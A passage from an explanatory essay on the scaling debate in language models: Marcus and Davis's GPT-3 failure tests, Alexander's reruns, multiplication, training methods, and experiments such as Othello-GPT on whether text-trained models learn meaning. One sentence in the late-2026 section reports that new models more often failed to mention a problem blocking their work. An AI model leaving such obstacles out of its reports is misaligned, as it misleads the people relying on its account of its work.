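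Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, at temperature 0, where GPT-3 always gives its most probable continuation, and at 0.7, which adds some randomness. For two of the six failures in the article, the other setting had produced an answer that Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In one prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The article printed the 0.7 answer, which drifted to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the temperature-0 answer, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. The other prompt was about getting a wide table through a doorway. The article printed the temperature-0 answer, which was to saw a door in half. The 0.7 answer was to take the table apart.

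In June 2022, Davis and Marcus ran 80 of the prompts on text-davinci-002, a newer version of GPT-3. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, 2022). The share of successes had risen from 45 to 50 percent. They called this only a slight improvement, but noted that bizarre answers had become much rarer.

However, the 2020 total combines results from both temperatures, while the 2022 total includes only results at 0.7. The first 21 situations that they ran at both temperatures in 2020 and again in 2022 allow a fairer comparison.

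| Version of GPT-3 | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

At the same temperature, the newer version succeeded four times as often. But when the old version always gave its most probable continuation, it did better than both of these results, so many of its failures in 2020 came from the random choice of words. Part of the difference may also come from length, because a short answer has less room for mistakes. For example, "You are now in a hospital bed" counted as a successful continuation after a drink of lubricant.

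Some answers got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered "seven" to Marcus's question about the frogs on a log, but the newer version answered "five". Davis and Marcus pointed out that developers want a new model to be better on average, and that nothing in the method guarantees it will still solve every problem its predecessor solved.

### Alexander and Marcus

The 2022 rerun was a response to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *My Bet*, Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model and somebody, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

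Alexander tested this by giving old failures to OpenAI's latest model. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one judges, and four and a half of the six in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. For example, it now gave the right location for clothes left at the dry cleaner's. He also tried a similar question for each prompt, to check that OpenAI had not added the right answers by hand.

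Alexander thought some of the failures were reasonable continuations of badly worded prompts. The model still completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Americans rarely tell one another that they are fluent in English, so a person from New Jersey who mentions being fluent in a language probably means a different one. When Alexander asked which first language someone from Trenton most likely has, the model's answer was English.

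Marcus and Davis anticipated this kind of defence in 2020. They found a wording that made GPT-3 classify the cranberry and grape juice as safe, but it required a long introduction and a choice between two answers. They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, so a user who needs the answer is no better off. That is a good reason not to rely on the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

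Davis and Marcus also objected that Alexander had been "tipping the scales" by rerunning only failures, which could reveal improvement but not deterioration. This is a serious problem when answers are random, because an unchanged model that is right half the time will answer about half of its earlier failures correctly on a second try.

Marcus granted that correct answers had become more likely, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think that the newer systems had acquired the cognitive models he considered necessary. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Alexander then gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He argued that although five-year-olds reason worse than adults, nobody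 thinks they are missing a part of the mind.

The comparison uses only one child, but it makes a fair point about what a wrong answer can prove. Alexander also admitted that his reruns could not prove Marcus wrong, because the developers of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have fixed each of its blunders without making it intelligent.

By this point the two men agreed on almost all the observable facts, including that each published failure tended to go away and that a determined critic could find another. They disagreed about what to expect next. A list of failures cannot settle that disagreement, because a critic who searches until something breaks will produce a list of about the same length whether the model fails half the time or one time in a thousand. Settling it would require writing questions in advance and giving them to successive models.

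Alexander's original bet, with a reader called Vitor, had clear terms but was about image generators. He won it in 2025, when an OpenAI model drew the scenes they had agreed on.

### Published questions and new ones

A published question may end up in the next model's training text. The economist Gary Smith suspected instead that someone had written GPT-3's answer to one of his questions by hand. *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022) recounts that he had asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and it variously answered yes, no, and that it depended on whether he had a TV. When he tried again that March, he got the same sensible warning twice, which looked to him like a script. But the newer GPT-3 varied less on other questions too. When Alexander and Davis separately gave it the story about the lawyer, the first fifteen words of the two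 answers were almost identical. A consistent answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone wrote it by hand.

Winograd schemas are a better documented case. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to decide what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" is changed to "small". Hector Levesque proposed these questions as a test of common sense that nobody could pass by searching the web. GPT-3 got nearly 90 percent right, but Brown and colleagues found 132 of the schemas in its training text. Its score was only slightly lower on the remaining schemas, so memorization explains little of the result.

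Other systems had already passed 90 percent after fine-tuning. Michael recalls a 2015 panel where someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's organizers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would then not be the test they had thought it was. In 2022 she, Marcus, Davis and two others published a history of the challenge, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis's next collection of failures, sets these questions aside because he was confident GPT-3 would do well on them.

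Morgenstern's answer is reasonable for any single test, and researchers did find clues in the Winograd questions that made them easier than intended. But Michael points out that someone who always gives this answer can never learn anything from a test.

New questions avoid the worst of these problems. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) uses new variants of a famous puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. GPT-3 answered that the rice cooker costs $160, which is the result of subtracting 40 from 200. The correct price is $80, since the food processor then costs $120. GPT-4 did not make mistakes of this kind. Its training data presumably included many discussions of the original puzzle, but their answer of five cents would have been wrong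 for the new variants.

#### Word overlap

Models that were larger or had more pretraining also did better on HANS, the word-overlap test that BERT had failed. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on the same flawed training set, MNLI. The larger BERT got 71 percent of HANS right, and RoBERTa, a similar model with much more pretraining, got 77 percent, about the same as people recruited online.

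The researchers traced the improvement to the few training examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. The better models learned more from these examples, and when the researchers removed them, the advantage largely disappeared. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare exceptions, but it had not taught them to ignore word overlap.

GPT-3 avoided most of the problem because it did not need fine-tuning. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), Si, Gan and colleagues report that it scored about 78 percent on MNLI and 75 percent on HANS, a much smaller drop than RoBERTa's. GPT-3 did worse than RoBERTa on MNLI, but it had not learned patterns specific to that test from hundreds of thousands of examples.

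#### LeCun's table

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he believed that no text in the world explains this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 managed it easily a year later.

GPT-4 probably did not learn the answer from the interview itself, because most of its training text dated from before September 2021. The claim that text leaves this out was never very plausible, since many stories describe people bumping into tables and spilling the drinks on them. A strict defender of LeCun might still say that pictures helped, because GPT-4 could also process images.

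#### Citing old failures

Bowman was writing about results like these in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. His main example was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test and found that the systems of the time often answered incorrectly as a result. Researchers kept citing this result as a fact about neural networks in general years after pretrained models had begun to do much better on the same test.

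Bowman's warning also applies in the other direction. A successful rerun on one new model shows only that the model can do the task under those conditions. It would be just as careless to conclude that the weakness has disappeared across all models and wordings.

### Multiplication

Some failures persisted through several rounds of scaling. In 2020, GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. Most people can multiply three-digit numbers on paper after primary school, but in *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu, Yejin Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59 percent of these problems right and ChatGPT 55 percent.

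The models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a small table. The first digit or two depend mostly on the leading digits, but each middle digit depends on many smaller products and on everything carried over from them. Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It then did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that transformers match pieces of calculations they have seen before and do not learn the general procedure.

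In that experiment, more parameters and more examples were not enough, but a different way of training helped. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out every step of a multiplication, then deleted the steps a few at a time while training continued, until the model gave the answer directly. With this method, the smallest GPT-2, which ordinary training could not get past four digits, got up to 99 percent of nine-digit multiplications right.

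When OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024, Yuntian Deng also tested it on multiplication. The model, which writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, multiplied numbers of up to about nine digits with decent accuracy. GPT-4o, which answered more directly, struggled beyond four. For most users the problem has since disappeared, because a model that can run code multiplies numbers of any length exactly. A network that has to produce a long product in one go, without special training, is still bad at it, as people are.

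### What did the fixing

In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, Alexander described the model he tested as bigger, but it probably wasn't. Marcus identified it as a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made from GPT-3 by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. OpenAI's researchers had found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Many of Marcus's prompts failed because GPT-3 treated a question as the start of a story. Training it to answer questions fixes that without teaching it anything new about the subject of the question.

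Companies usually change several things at once, so the best evidence comes from experiments that changed one thing. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems they gave to text-davinci-002, the model Davis and Marcus had just tested. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a finished text predictor on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote out its reasoning, and a program rewarded it when the final answer was right.

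| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, from 13 to 175 billion parameters | Adding three-digit numbers | under 10% | 80% |
| One sentence in the prompt | School word problems | 10% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning | A US high-school mathematics competition | 16% | 71% |

The rows use different tests, so they cannot show which change matters most, but they do show that each can make a large difference by itself. DeepSeek's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that text prediction had left the model without any ability to reason, because the reward indicated only whether the model had succeeded, not how to reason. But the result also means that prediction alone had not made the ability reliable.

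Tools also helped. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a 2023 study in which he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave GPT-4 access to a mathematics program and a system for running code. The tools made GPT-4 much better at mathematics and science problems, though it often had trouble putting a problem into a form they could use.

Size still mattered, because some of the other methods depended on it. Wei, Wang and colleagues found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that showing a model examples worked out step by step helped only when the model had around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, so a researcher who first tried the technique on GPT-2 might reasonably have abandoned it.

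Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23, so these models had at most about 320 times as much computation. By the formula Brown and colleagues fitted in 2020, that increase alone would lower the loss by about a quarter.

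An outside estimate supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers can match a model three years later with about a two-hundredth of the computation. "Algorithmic" is a broad term here that includes better data and better training methods. Such estimates also cannot cleanly separate the effect of methods from that of size when a method works only on large models. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better methods.

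The skeptics who said that simply enlarging GPT-2 would not be enough therefore have some support. But most of the methods that helped were still built around the same kind of network, and the skeptics had recommended few of them. Bender and Koller came closest to doing so when they exempted labelled data and feedback from their argument.

### What models can do in late 2026

The old prompts are no longer informative, because current models are far more capable. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI systems have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI released its refutation with a computer-checked proof in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that a Claude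 model found the central algorithm without human input.

Proofs may be a special case, since a computer can check them. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Marcus asked for, because it puts a model in unfamiliar environments. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of them, and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, so results still depend a good deal on how a model is tested.

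Models also still make mistakes that a careful colleague would not. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) acknowledges that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention a problem that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a failure of reliability, which was always Marcus's main complaint, but it is very different from losing count of the trophies on a table.

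Marcus has attributed this progress to the addition of the parts he wanted. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that the newest models did so much better because they could run programs, which manipulate symbols. He still thought language models on their own were unreliable and lacked proper models of the world.

He has a point about tools, since ordinary programs now usually do exact arithmetic and check proofs, and his 2020 proposal did call for a hybrid of networks and symbols. But he also called for engineers to supply a large store of knowledge and procedures for reasoning with it, and nobody gave these models either one. The network learned its knowledge from data, and it selects which program to write and how to use the result. DeepSeek's model improved from 16 to 71 percent without running any programs.

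## Whether text-trained models acquired meaning

Testing Bender and Koller's claim about data requires a model that has learned only from form. Since 2021, researchers have run several experiments on such models, some of them close to the tests Bender and Koller proposed. In many of these experiments, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to see whether they represent anything besides words.

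Bender and Koller anticipated appeals to evidence from a network's internal representations. They wrote that these representations are not conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations, and are not intents either, because nobody could build a coconut catapult from them. An experiment with a board game gives some reason to doubt the first claim.

### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs around it, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

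The model, Othello-GPT, received each move as a single token, such as "A4". It was given no information about the board, the colours of the discs or which squares are next to each other. Its main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. Before training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93 percent of the time, and afterwards 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization does not explain this. Another copy, trained without any of the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

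The model might have learned thousands of rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which, or it might work out the position on the board and predict from that. Li and colleagues looked for the board with a probe, a second and much smaller network:

1. They ran many games through Othello-GPT and recorded its activations after each move.
2. They trained the probe to predict from those activations whether each square was black, white or empty.
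3. They tested the probe on examples that they had held back from its training.

A linear probe, the simplest kind, only takes weighted sums of the activations. It got at least 20 percent of squares wrong on the trained model, not much better than about 27 percent on an untrained one. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7 percent wrong on the trained model, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained one.

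This shows that the activations correlate with the board, but not that the model uses this information. To test this, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one chosen disc had changed colour. Then they let Othello-GPT finish its computation. The input moves had not changed, so its predictions would have stayed the same if the board representation had no effect on them.

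The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues counted an error whenever the model's top predictions included an illegal move or left out a legal one, judging by the altered board. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* treats such interventions as confirming that the representation plays a causal role in the predictions, which a probe alone cannot establish.

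The representation was simpler than it had looked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Labelling discs this way suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same on every turn. The researchers could flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a fixed vector to the activations, which worked as well as the earlier method. The linear probes' accuracy also makes it harder to argue that the original probe had worked out the board by itself, since a linear probe only takes weighted sums and can compute very little.

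However, Nanda and colleagues found that the model's internal board does not fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and it did so more often as the game went on. As the board fills up, any empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder method may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model probably uses both the board and a cruder method.

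*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the main result with seven other language models trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that tracks a changing situation.

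By Bender and Koller's definition, a list of Othello moves is form, and the board is something outside it. Othello-GPT recovered the state of the board from lists of moves, so a system trained to predict form can learn more than which forms go together. Training alone also produced something like the record of a situation that Marcus wanted engineers to design.

But Othello is an especially favourable case. The moves determine the board exactly, the board has only 64 squares, and every game in the main training set is legal. When Li and colleagues instead trained the model on roughly 110,000 games from real championships, its first choice of move was illegal 5 percent of the time and the probe got at least 9 percent of squares wrong. English text is a harder case, because writers leave out most of what is going on around them and some of what they write is false.

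### Programs and the Java test

In Bender and Koller's Java test, a model trained only on code must predict what a program will print. The closest experiment is Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), which used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

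The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. Five pairs of grids, written as text, preceded each program and showed the grid before and after the program ran. The text never showed the robot's position in between. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer to predict the next token of the text, then had it write programs for new pairs of grids. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of its programs correctly turned the first grid in each pair into the second.

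The model learned to write well-formed and varied programs before it learned to write correct ones. For the first half of training it mostly repeated itself, and at one point it answered every request with nine instructions to pick up a marker. Over the next quarter of training its programs became much more varied, but only about 25 percent were correct by the end of that period. Most of the improvement in correctness came in the last quarter.

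Jin and Rinard then tested whether the model's activations tracked the robot. As the model wrote each instruction, they used a probe to predict the robot's direction at that point, its distance from its starting position and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The strongest of their three probes averaged 82 percent accuracy. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in line with the share of correct programs.

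The obvious objection is that the activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and a probe trained on enough examples could learn to carry them out itself. An earlier control for this problem, by Hewitt and Liang, trains a second probe on random labels. It would not help here, because no probe could work out random positions from a list of instructions, and the second probe would therefore fail even if the objection were right.

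Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. In one version, "turn right" means "turn left" and vice versa. In another, every instruction gets a new meaning; for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They kept the programs and the model's activations the same, calculated where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that. If the activations encoded only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

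| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| One extra layer | 79% | 77% | 67% |
| Two extra layers | 82% | 81% | 76% |

The new probes did worse in every case, and Jin and Rinard concluded that part of the accuracy must come from the model. That seems right, but it is uncertain how much. The largest drops came from the version that changes every instruction's meaning, which is also harder to follow. With the real meanings, the two marker instructions leave the robot where it is, but with the new ones every instruction is a turn or a step. Even a probe working only from a list of instructions would find this harder. Swapping left and right is a cleaner comparison, and it lowered accuracy by two to six points. Li and colleagues had altered their model's representation of the board to see whether its output changed,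 but Jin and Rinard did not run a similar test on the representation of the robot.

This was also not quite the Java test, because the training text included inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller had excluded. But they had written that a learner would need special equipment to use unit tests, and Jin and Rinard's ordinary transformer had none. It was trained to predict the grids like any other text, and it still learned to use them. Unit tests in real code give language models the same kind of help, though in a much messier form.

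### Colours and directions

In Bender and Koller's photograph test, a model has no links between words and pictures. Michael had replied that a few such links might be enough for the octopus to work out the rest of its colour words.

There was already some reason to think that text reveals how colours are related. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. According to Jin and Rinard's summary, the two have a similar geometry.

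Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, came close to testing Michael's idea directly. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts that paired colour names with the three numbers a computer uses to display each colour, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. Each prompt contained six basic colours and 57 others from one region, such as shades of red. The model then had to name a colour outside that region, such as navy blue, from its numbers. For directions, the prompt showed grids of zeros with a single 1. The examples might cover north and east, and the model then had to name south and west.

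The web has many tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 could have memorized the answers. Patel and Pavlick controlled for this by rotating all the colours or directions together, which changed what every name referred to but preserved the relations between the names. Someone told that east is now called "north", for example, can infer that west is called "south". In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations.

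| Concepts | Largest GPT-2, real world | GPT-3, real world | GPT-3, rotated | GPT-3, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 14% | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 13% | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 10% | 23% | 21% | 11% |

These figures count only a model's most probable answer. GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the real one and much worse in the random ones, so it was using relations it had learned from text. Its mistakes were often sensible, such as "wine" for dark red. On directions, the smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing among the possible answers, while GPT-3 did roughly twice as well as guessing.

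The model still did much worse than Michael's octopus, who recognizes lavender at once. GPT-3 was usually wrong, even with generous scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". The colours were also given as strings of digits, and Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that few of the things people see and feel can be written down so neatly.

### Photographs

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected GPT-J, a language model trained on text, to a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. The connection was a single linear map, which can rotate, stretch and combine the numbers but can do little else. They left both networks unchanged and trained only the map, using real pictures with captions, until GPT-J produced suitable captions. Such a simple map should fail if the two networks represented the world in unrelated ways.

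The experiment compared image networks that had learned with different amounts of help from language.

| Image network | What it learned from | Captions that name the right animal | Correct answers about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59% | 40% |
| NF-ResNet | Pictures sorted into named categories | 43% | 39% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 13% | 32% |
| Untrained network | Nothing | 0.4% | 37% |

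Only BEIT is relevant to Bender and Koller's test, because the other two trained networks had already learned from words. Its 13 percent is far better than an untrained network's score. When GPT-J named the wrong animal, its answer was also about as close to the right one with BEIT as with the other networks. It might call a squirrel a rabbit, for example, but was less likely to call it a whale. BEIT and GPT-J had apparently arrived at similar broad categories, one from pictures and the other from text, but BEIT's training did not particularly encourage it to separate similar-looking animals that people call by different names.

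The last column is closer to the photograph test, which includes questions such as how many dogs are jumping. GPT-J got 37 percent of such questions right without a picture, by guessing likely answers. It did worse when given image input from BEIT.

The linear map also relied on captions, which provide the connection between words and pictures that the test forbids. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) did without captions in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. In text, "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck", and pictures of cats are closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of trucks. Without being given any correct pairs, their program looks for the way of pairing words with groups of pictures that makes the two sets of distances agree best.

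They found that this works for many sets of concepts, and they built a simple image classifier that did better than chance without ever seeing a labelled picture. This is the most direct evidence on the photograph test against Bender and Koller, who had written that the octopus could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects because he has never observed any. A program that compares distances can sometimes do this with pictures if it has a collection of unlabelled ones.

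It could not always do this, and Schnaus and colleagues developed a way to choose sets of concepts that were likely to match well. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), a paper from November, proposes making such matching reliable by using collections of networks instead of one pair. Matching the word "dog" with pictures of dogs is also much easier than counting how many of the dogs are jumping.

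### Translation without translated sentences

Bender and Koller had said that accurate translation by systems that never see a translated sentence would seem to count against their argument. In 2020 such systems still did worse than those that learn from translations. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) compared the two methods on similar amounts of text. The systems trained without translated sentences scored 2.9 points lower on the standard scale for French and English, and 5.7 points lower for Russian and English, which differ more in grammar and do not share an alphabet.

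The two collections of text also had to cover similar subjects. Both language pairs scored in the 20s when the subjects were similar, but French scored 3.9 and Russian 0.7 when they were not, scores so low that the output was nearly useless. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) studied ten translation tasks in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* In every experiment, a system trained on only 50,000 translated sentences beat the best systems trained without any.

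These results support Bender and Koller's caution, but the failures also suggest why the method works at all. A system can match up two languages only if their speakers write about the same things, so it depends on information about the world that both sets of texts share. Today's chatbots translate far better, but they are a poor test of the condition because the web contains many pages in more than one language.

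A newer experiment applies the same idea to language models. Many search engines use models that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Two such models usually produce lists that have nothing obvious in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to convert one model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing the same text in both. Their program learns conversions in both directions under three main constraints:

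- The converted embeddings should look, as a group, like ones that the second model really produced.
- Converting an embedding there and back should return the original.
- Texts that were close together before conversion should still be close together afterwards.

They tested the converted embeddings of new texts against 8,192 candidates. For models trained only on text, the closest candidate was the right one 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. On hospital records, which were quite unlike the training text, the success rate ranged from 1 to 100 percent. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) follows up using only linear conversions.

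The result is strong evidence that different models find much the same structure in text, but weaker evidence about meaning, because the conversion is between two sets of text embeddings. Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary, would not be much better off after matching its entries to those of a second Chinese dictionary. Jha and colleagues also tried CLIP, which was trained partly on pictures, and the success rate ranged from 0 to 72 percent. But they still converted CLIP's embeddings of sentences, not of pictures.

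### Relations and what they refer to

The rotated worlds ruled out memorization, but they also provide a good argument for Bender and Koller's position. GPT-3 could work with a world in which "north" meant east about as well as with the real one. It had learned from text how the directions are related, and it got their orientation from the examples in the prompt. Othello-GPT has a similar limitation. Its training data would have been the same if the 64 squares were towns and the discs were flags, and the knowledge that they were squares came from the researchers.

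How serious this is depends on how symmetrical the relations are. Rotating a compass by 90 degrees preserves every relation between its points, but most of the world is less regular. Someone who tried to exchange dogs and trucks would also have to exchange barking with engine noise, vets with mechanics, and everything else people write about either, and eventually something would not fit. Matching words with pictures works because of such irregularities, and as the number of concepts grows, fewer wrong pairings should fit well. Schnaus and colleagues also cite the "platonic representation hypothesis", according to which image and language models represent the world more similarly as they and their datasets get larger. If that is right, scale reduces the amount of grounding a text model needs, though the matching still requires some contact with pictures or objects.

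These experiments show that form carries a good deal of recoverable information about the world, and that ordinary next-word prediction can extract some of it. They provide little evidence against Bender and Koller's claim that it is "hopeless" to reconstruct people's intents from form alone, because the position of a disc or a robot is a fact about a situation rather than something a speaker wants to convey. Anyone who defines meaning as a relation between expressions and intents can accept all of these results and still deny that the models have acquired meaning.

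That defence does not apply to programs, because Bender and Koller's definition of a Java program's meaning mentions only inputs and outputs, not anyone's intentions. By that standard, Jin and Rinard's model learned at least part of the meaning of its small programming language from text, with the help of example inputs and outputs.

Piantadosi and Hill would go further. If meaning is conceptual role, it consists of relations among a system's internal states, so one has to examine those states, and not just the model's design, to tell whether a model has it. On their account, experiments on colour words and Othello boards are direct evidence of meaning, and the rotated compass is no objection, because a concept can have its role without a referent. *To Dissect an Octopus* suggests a way to make progress without settling the definition. It draws on the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's view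 that understanding consists of many separate capabilities, so one can ask which of them a system can acquire from form alone. For text-trained models, the list now includes tracking a board from a game's moves and sorting animals into broad kinds, but these experiments do not show that the models can answer a new question about a photograph.

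## How many researchers believed in scale before GPT-3

Nobody appears to have surveyed NLP researchers about scale before GPT-3, so the share who believed in it is unknown. The first large poll on the subject, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), came two years later. It lists two surveys of the field from before GPT-3, one about research ethics and the other about posting papers online before peer review.

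The remaining evidence is people's memories, the models that companies built, and later polls. The answer also depends on what believing in scale means. By 2019 few people doubted that a larger model would get better scores, and Rogers assumed this when complaining about leaderboards. People disagreed about whether models would keep improving with size until they solved the field's hard problems or became generally intelligent.

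### What academics remember

Several academics recall paying little attention to the transformer when it appeared in 2017. McCoy, who later helped create the HANS test, told Quanta Magazine that his research team discussed that summer whether to look into transformers, and everyone concluded that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Potts said the transformer paper passed him by. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University remembered a Google workshop at which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, stressed how little the design drew on knowledge of language. Many academics, already uneasy about neural networks taking over their field, came away thinking that this one was "all just hacks".

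Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin ran a reading group on the paper and was unimpressed, but his student Nazneen Rajani recalls thinking that it looked like a turning point. Mooney still considers the transformer the wrong model of how to process language, but he said he hadn't realized that a "conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things if trained on a lot of data.

Only Mooney's recollection is about scale. The others are about a new network for machine translation, and someone could have dismissed that network in 2017 while still expecting larger networks to do better than smaller ones.

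Bowman's account is more useful because it covers the period between BERT and GPT-3. He often had to check the results that people submitted to a benchmark's leaderboard, and he noticed that more and more of them came from old or simple ideas applied at a larger scale. According to Bowman, the "background assumption" at the time was that transformers would not get much better than BERT "without new breakthroughs". He gradually came to think that how far the models would go depended mainly on scale.

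This is the most direct testimony about what the field expected before GPT-3, but it is one person's impression of what other people assumed, recalled about five years later. Bowman had also changed his mind by then and joined a company that trains very large models. People who turned out to be right may remember their colleagues as more certain than they were.

Julian Michael, who wrote *To Dissect an Octopus*, saw the same records broken as a doctoral student. He concluded that larger models would do better on any benchmark researchers could come up with, and his reaction was "I don't find this inherently interesting." So he believed in scale in one sense but did not want to work on it. Rogers remembers her research group deciding to study BERT simply because it was the trend.

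### Scale as low-status work

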